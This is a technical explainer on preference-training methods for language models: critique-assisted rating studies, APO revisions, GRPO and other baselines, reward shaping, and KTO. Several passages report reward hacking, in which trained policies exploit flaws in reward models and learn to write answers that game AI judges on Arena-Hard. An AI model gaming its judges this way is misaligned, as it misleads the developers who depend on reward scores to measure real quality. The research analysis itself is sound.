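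The quotations stopped helping as people gained practice. In a later round, unassisted raters' accuracy on the whole set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full critique with its confidence level significantly reduced accuracy. A developer who tests an assistant on new annotators may therefore be wrong about its effect a few weeks later.

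*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit to showing both sides of a case. In its first experiment, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. The half who first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers moved less towards its preferred answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and neither group beat the chatbot.

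In a second experiment, 106 freelancers each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and had about 20 minutes per question to check them online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help, as the group that had it got 73% right and the other group 74%. Experts had judged that whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one item on the list would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The list may have failed because useful items were often mixed with unhelpful ones, and people who already believed the answer followed the unhelpful ones.

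A critique can also make judges agree. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper prove very little, but we'd expect a narrower range if everyone relied on the same list of flaws. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), which had people judge critiques of critiques, suggests that earlier critiques help by framing the next judgment. That framing would be harmful if the first critique had missed the main problem.

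### A revised draft against a fresh answer

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether revisions give a cleaner training signal, using AI-written pairs meant to differ only where the difference matters. The researchers had Llama 3 8B answer 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve each answer while changing as little as possible. They then used the original answer as the losing response and the revision as the winning one.

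For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo also answered each prompt without seeing the draft, and the researchers paired that answer with the same kind of draft. The same strong model therefore wrote the preferred answers in both sets, but only the revisions were based on the drafts. In another set, Llama answered each prompt twice and GPT-4 Turbo chose the better response.

The revisions tended to change more than necessary. In one example, Llama's draft miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table, and the revision corrected the number but also added that the city is famous for its food. On average, a draft and its revision shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two answers by Llama and 24% for a draft and a fresh GPT-4 Turbo answer.

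The researchers trained Llama on each set with DPO and with a new method called APO-zero, then tested it on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the change in score for each method, averaged over 18 points during training.

| Training pairs | DPO, June test | DPO, August test | APO-zero, June test | APO-zero, August test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
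| Draft and GPT-4 Turbo's revision | −1.7 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Draft and GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |
| Two answers by Llama, one chosen | +0.6 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +2.2 |

Revisions beat fresh answers in every column, by at least five points. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that preference training uses any difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one. Two independent answers differ in many irrelevant ways, so the model may learn GPT-4 Turbo's habits instead of what makes its answers better.

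When the researchers trained Llama only to imitate the winners, fresh answers raised the August score by an average of 2.7 points, while revisions raised it by 0.9. Starting from the draft therefore seems to make a pair better for comparison without making the winner better to imitate.

The advantage of revisions over ordinary judged pairs is much less certain. With DPO, revisions did worse than judged pairs on the June test and about as well on the August test. The paper's main result is a gain of 7.65 points on the June test with APO-zero, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. That figure is from the best of 18 training checkpoints, and choosing a checkpoint by its test score tends to exaggerate the gain. With DPO, the best gain from the same revisions was only 0.55 points. On AlpacaEval, the best result from judged pairs was a gain of 7.6 points, compared with 5.1 for revisions with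 APO-zero.

### What "anchored" means in the training objective

The anchor in anchored preference optimization (APO) is the probability that the model assigned to a response before training, not an answer that a judge sees. It serves as a fixed point for measuring how far training has moved the model.

DPO measures the change in each response's probability as a gain, which starts at zero, and rewards a larger gap between the winner's gain and the loser's. The gap can grow when the winner becomes more likely and the loser less likely, but also when both become more likely or both become less likely. For example, if the winner's probability halves while the loser's falls to a tenth of its original value, the gap grows and DPO rewards the change.

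APO adds a direction for each response. Writing σ(x) for 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and W and L for the gains of the winner and loser multiplied by the scaling factor β, two versions minimise these losses:

APO-zero: σ(L) − σ(W)
APO-down: σ(W) − σ(W − L)

APO-zero pushes the winner's gain up and the loser's down. The curve σ is steepest at zero, so the push on each response is strongest before its probability has changed and weakens as the probability moves away from its starting value. In DPO, the strength of the push depends only on the gap between the two gains. Both probabilities can still fall under APO-zero, but on pairs held back from training it kept both higher than DPO did.

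APO-down lowers the probability of both responses, and lowers the loser's more. This is useful when even the winner is worse than what the model already writes. Suppose the winner deserves 8 out of 10, the loser 6, and the model's usual answer 9. Making the winner more likely would make the model worse, even though the preference is correct.

The results fit this reasoning. In one set of pairs from an existing collection, models weaker than Llama had written about 80% of the winners. APO-down worked best on that set, with an average gain of 0.6 points on the June test, while DPO lost 0.7. On GPT-4 Turbo's revisions, which were usually better than Llama's own answers, APO-down lost 5.2 points and APO-zero gained 2.9. The right way to train on a preference pair depends on how good the model already is, as well as on which response was better.

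## Using the current model's own output as the baseline

A model improves during training, so a baseline that suits it at the start may be far too weak by the end. Developers can avoid this by using the current model's own outputs as the baseline. In annotation, people choose between two responses from the current model. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm compares each response with others the model has just generated, usually using an AI judge or a reward model instead of a person.

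### Comparing fresh outputs in rounds

Iterative training alternates between annotation and training, and the improved policy generates the next pairs of responses each time. The standard a response has to meet therefore rises as the model improves.

In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues normally had people compare clips of the agent's recent behaviour throughout training. In one variation, people made all their comparisons at the start, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

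Language model developers usually collect comparisons in batches. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the cycle of collecting comparisons and retraining could be repeated, but most of their comparisons used outputs from models trained on demonstrations, and only some used outputs from models trained with reinforcement learning. Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3 and collected new preferences on its latest models' outputs each time. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO.

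### What stays comparable between rounds

A recorded preference still holds for its own pair after the model improves, but it doesn't show how good either response was. A response that people rejected in the sixth round may be better than one they chose in the first.

Win rates against the current model's own output also don't show how good the model is, because two samples from one policy each win half the time on average, whether the policy is terrible or excellent. To measure progress, developers need some comparisons between outputs from different rounds. If the second version beats the first 65% of the time and the third beats the second 65% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the third would beat the first 78% of the time. That prediction could be too high, because Chatbot Arena votes between versions of one model were more one-sided than the models' other results implied.

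The estimate also fails if preferences form a cycle, because a policy could then beat its predecessor in every round and end up where it started. A few comparisons with the original model would reveal this.

Reward scores are no easier to compare. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 2 from the first round's reward model may therefore mean something different from a 2 in the sixth round, or even from a 2 on another prompt in the first.

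Pooling the data from all rounds doesn't fully solve this. If people never compare early responses with late ones, no label shows which group is better, and the reward model has to infer that from what the responses have in common. Including a few old responses in each new round would supply the missing comparisons.

### A baseline that cancels out

In reinforcement learning, developers can subtract a baseline from the reward without changing what the policy learns on average. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, and r(y) its reward. Let ∇log π(y) be the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make y more probable. The average update is the policy gradient:

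average update = E[r(y) × ∇log π(y)]

Here E means the average over responses sampled from the policy. Now subtract a baseline b that doesn't depend on which response the policy sampled. The update changes by the average of b × ∇log π(y), which is:

b × Σ π(y) × ∇π(y) / π(y) = b × ∇Σ π(y) = b × ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1, so their sum can't change and the baseline drops out.

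Individual updates do change, though. Suppose a policy writes response A or B with equal probability. A earns a reward of 10, and B earns 9. The policy has one parameter, and increasing it makes A more likely. The gradient ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

| Baseline (invented) | Update after sampling A | Update after sampling B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.00 | −4.50 | +0.25 |
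| 9.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 20 | −5.00 | +5.50 | +0.25 |

Without a baseline, the policy moves sharply towards whichever response it happens to sample, and A's small advantage shows only after many samples. With a baseline of 9.5, every update is exactly right. A baseline of 20 makes the updates slightly noisier than using no baseline. The best baseline is therefore close to the reward the policy usually gets, which is why the policy's own outputs are useful for setting it.

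Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, uses the current model's own responses as the baseline. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. That average includes the response being scored, so the baseline isn't quite independent of the response. In a group of eight, this shrinks the average update to seven-eighths of its size but leaves its direction unchanged. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) describes an unbiased alternative that averages only the other responses' rewards.

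GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Afanasyev and Iov cite a proof that this introduces bias when the group is small. The division also changes how much each prompt counts. If two responses score 10 and 0 on one prompt, and 10 and 9.9 on another, the algorithm treats the two gaps as equally large.

### When the baseline changes the reward

The proof assumes that a response gets the same reward with or without a baseline. This assumption fails if seeing the baseline changes how a judge scores the response.

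A shift in the scores would still cancel out, but only if it affected every response equally. In the invented example from the first section, A was worth 74 and B 70, but B gained 8 points because it resembled the reference. If the model is equally likely to produce A and B, the average update should be +1 in favour of A (a quarter of the 4-point gap). With the reference in view, it is −1, so training makes the worse response more likely, and more samples would only make it do so more reliably.

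Developers create a similar risk when they tell an AI judge which answer is the good one. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the judge to pick the better of "a model-generated answer that may need improvement" and "a high-quality reference answer". In tests of synthetic speech, labelling the human recording widened its lead. If the prompt's labels raise the reference's score by 2 Bradley–Terry units, an equally good answer from the policy would win only 12% of the time. The prompt forbids the judge to mention the reference in its written critique, but this doesn't remove the labels' influence on the verdict.

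### Rewards that fade against a fixed answer

Using the chance of beating a fixed answer as the reward can cause a problem even if the judge is perfectly fair. That chance follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest when the two answers are equally good and flattens as one becomes better than the other. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning.

| Policy's lead in Bradley–Terry units | Chance of winning | Slope of the chance | Slope of its logarithm |
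|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.045 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.047 |

Once the policy leads by 3 units, a small improvement adds less than a fifth as much expected reward as it does at equal quality. It is also harder to detect from wins and losses, requiring about 5.5 times as many verdicts. This is because the variance of one verdict, p(1 − p), equals the slope, so the number of verdicts needed is proportional to 1 divided by the slope. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, makes the updates larger again but also amplifies the noise.

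A policy can exploit flaws in a reward model to earn very high scores without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. To limit this, some developers want each further gain in score to add less reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the chance of beating a response from the starting model as the reward, a method called Preference as Reward. The reward model scores the two responses separately, so the baseline can't affect the score the policy's response gets. The baseline only determines where the policy starts on the curve that converts scores into rewards.

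The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model, for one pass through the data with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to predict rewards. With the raw reward, the model's performance collapsed, and its win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, was 0.1%. With Preference as Reward, the win rate was 70.8%.

The limit on the reward probably explains most of that difference. Rescaling rewards to lie between their running minimum and maximum, with no reference response, gave 67.0%. The baseline did help in a separate test, where S-shaped curves centred on the reference response led to higher win rates than uncentred ones. One reference response per prompt was enough. Fu and colleagues report that their method barely improves the best checkpoint and mainly prevents the decline that follows it.

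Wang, Nagpal and colleagues train on the logarithm of the chance of winning, which rises steeply when the policy is losing and flattens when it is well ahead. In their example, two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Training on raw scores can multiply the odds of the second response over the first by 10, although a person might hardly notice the difference. With the logarithm, the factor is 1.01.

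For harmlessness, their baseline was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's responses fall below. The method reduced reward hacking in their own experiments, but when Fu and colleagues tried it, the trained model won only 47.6% of comparisons with the starting model. The two teams used different models and data, so it is unclear why the results differ.

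### Contrastive rewards

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler baseline. Before training, the starting model writes up to five responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. During training, the algorithm subtracts the average of those scores from each new response's score.

Shen and colleagues argue that this makes the policy rely less on prompts where the reward model is unreliable. But the baseline is constant for any given prompt, so by the proof above it can't change the average update and can only reduce noise.

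Their method also rescales the rewards, which could matter more than subtracting the baseline. Subtraction makes the rewards smaller, so they multiply the results to restore the original average. If rewards average 8 and baselines average 6, the results average 2 and are multiplied by four. PPO balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Multiplying the reward weakens the penalty relative to the reward, and some of the benefit may come from this.

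People and GPT-4 together judged the resulting models against ordinary PPO on about 100 prompts per task. The table shows wins minus losses.

| Baseline responses per prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15.7 | +2.9 |
| 3 | +11.7 | +14.7 |
| 5 | +17.7 | +18.5 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that more baseline responses work better. This is plausible, because an average of five is less noisy than a single response, but each figure has a margin of error of roughly 13 to 17 points. On a third task, summarisation, some of the published differences have the opposite sign from what the win and loss rates beside them imply.

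### One of the policy's own samples as the reference

A baseline from the starting model becomes outdated as the policy improves. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a temporary one. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt, for example 16, and the algorithm picks one at random as the reference. An AI judge compares each of the others with the reference, and a response earns +1 if it wins and −1 if it doesn't.

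The policy can't outperform this baseline on average, because the baseline is the current policy's own output. A single baseline sample can still be unusually good or bad, and then nearly every response gets the same reward. The algorithm therefore skips a prompt if 13 or more of the 16 rewards are the same.

Jia and colleagues first considered using a good response from an earlier step as the reference. They rejected the idea because the policy's responses soon became better than the reference, but they don't report figures for that version.

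Writing-Zero started as a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned. Training raised its score on the paper's own writing test from 1.23 to 3.84. The same starting model trained with GRPO and an ordinary reward model reached 2.83, and some of its answers became gibberish. That model also added an average of 417 characters or tokens of self-justification to its answers, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero (the paper doesn't give the unit).

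This difference can't all be credited to the temporary reference, because the judge changed as well. Human evaluators also saw a smaller difference. They compared two versions of an already fine-tuned model on 166 prompts, and preferred the one trained with the temporary reference in 28 cases and the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 18. The other 120 were ties, and the 28 to 18 split could easily be chance.

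*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the judge compares one random response with all the others in both orders. For a group of eight, this takes 14 judgments instead of the 56 needed for all pairs. According to the paper, the rewards should be more consistent than with random pairs, since every other response is compared with the same one.

A temporary reference should also be safer if the judge favours answers that resemble it. A fixed gold answer would push the policy towards the same wording every time, whereas random samples from the policy have only the policy's own style.

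Using the current model's own output as the baseline doesn't protect against a judge's other flaws. If every response in a group exploits the same flaw, the one that exploits it best still gets the highest reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded each response by its average win rate against the rest of its group. The policy still showed severe reward hacking when trained with a judge that didn't reason before answering. When trained with a reasoning judge, it scored well with the stronger judge used as the standard, but it got its high score on Arena-Hard by learning to write answers that exploit AI judges.

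### Fixed anchors against fresh samples

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of baseline and slightly favoured the fixed one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and an AI judge that explains its reasoning. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses. In one version, each response earned a point for every other response it beat. In a second, it earned a point for each anchor it beat, out of eight written by a fixed reference policy. A third version scored each response by the judge's confidence that it was better than the current policy's default answer.

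| Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Judge's confidence against one current answer | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins against the other fresh samples | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against fixed anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |

Counting wins clearly worked better than using the judge's confidence, but the advantage of fixed anchors over fresh samples was much smaller. Across two sizes of judge, two styles of training and five benchmarks, fixed anchors did better in 16 of 20 comparisons, by an average of 0.8 points. Using fixed anchors also produced more judgments, because comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64, whereas eight responses form only 28 pairs. Adding anchors generally helped, but with 256 the results levelled off or got slightly worse.

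Wang, Zhu and colleagues also make a theoretical argument for fixed anchors. If the anchors come from the current policy, each update improves them too, which adds a "drift" term to the gradient. The algebra is right, but an algorithm that included this term would learn nothing, because two samples from the same policy always have a 50% chance of beating each other, which makes the full gradient zero. GRPO avoids this by treating the verdicts as fixed numbers, so each update improves the policy relative to a snapshot of itself. The drift matters only between updates, when a response that once earned a high reward starts to earn less.

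This result is consistent with the choice made for Writing-Zero. The best version with fixed anchors, which also used repeated votes by the judge, raised the AlpacaEval score from 27.4 to 41.3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means the trained policy would beat its starting point about 65% of the time. At that lead, the slope of the reward is still 0.23, close to its maximum. Writing-Zero started from a model with no fine-tuning and improved far more, so a fixed baseline would probably have become too easy to beat. If a policy beat each of eight anchors 95% of the time, about two-thirds of its responses would beat all eight and earn identical rewards.

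### KTO and its reference point

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) builds a reference point into the training objective. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the method on Kahneman and Tversky's theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses. KTO uses responses individually labeled "desirable" or "undesirable", so it doesn't need preference pairs.

KTO uses the same gain as DPO, which measures how much more probable a response has become. It compares this gain with a reference point, z₀, which is the average gain of the responses that the current policy itself would write. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the original. Training maximises the following values, where σ is the S-shaped curve from above:

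value of a desirable response = λ_D × σ(β × [gain − z₀])
value of an undesirable response = λ_U × σ(β × [z₀ − gain])

The developer sets the scaling factor β and the two weights, λ_D and λ_U. Because z₀ is inside the curve, it affects how much each example counts instead of cancelling out like a subtracted baseline. With β at 0.1 and z₀ at 5, a desirable response with a gain of 5 is at the steepest part of the curve. One with a gain of 35 is 3 units past that point after scaling by β, where the slope is only 0.045. A desirable response with a gain of −25 also has little effect, which is useful if someone mislabelled it, but not if it is a good answer that is hard for the model to learn.

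Sampling new responses to calculate z₀ would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, averaging the gains of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. The estimate is biased, but Ethayarajh and colleagues defend it by noting that people's reference points would be biased too, because people remember recent outputs best.

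KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even when both used the same preference data. In a human evaluation with 214 comparisons per method, people preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's answers 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model's answers. KTO still beat DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples and gave the remaining ones more weight.

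The researchers also changed parts of the objective and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, undesirable responses weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, desirable responses weighted double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

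Fixing the reference point at zero lowered both scores, but KTO still did better than DPO. The GSM8K scores are all multiples of 0.5, so the test probably had about 200 questions, giving a margin of error of around 7 points. The drop from 53.5 to 49.5 could therefore be chance, but KTO's lead over DPO is too large to be chance.

Newer papers don't settle how KTO compares with current methods. SLIME and RRC, both from 2026, test their methods against DPO and a variant called SimPO, but not against KTO.

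### Why KTO's success doesn't show that raters are loss-averse

KTO's default setting weights desirable and undesirable responses equally, so it contains no loss aversion, and these results are not evidence that raters are loss-averse. Doubling the weight on undesirable responses, which is close to the factor of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gambles, cut the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6 to 30.5. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable responses the same total weight as undesirable ones or up to 50% more. Giving desirable responses more weight is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest weighting undesirable responses more heavily for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more.

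These weights reflect what makes a model score well on benchmarks, and nobody estimated them from raters' behaviour. The gains and losses in the formula are changes in the model's probabilities, which raters never see, and z₀ measures how far the model has moved during training. A rater who compared every response with a gold answer could have produced the same labels as one who had no reference point.

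KTO's advantage also has explanations that don't involve psychology. Its curve limits the influence of mislabelled examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that when raters contradict each other, KTO with equal weights moves towards the majority's choice in cases where DPO can end up favouring the minority's. They add that people almost certainly judge text differently from how they value gambles.
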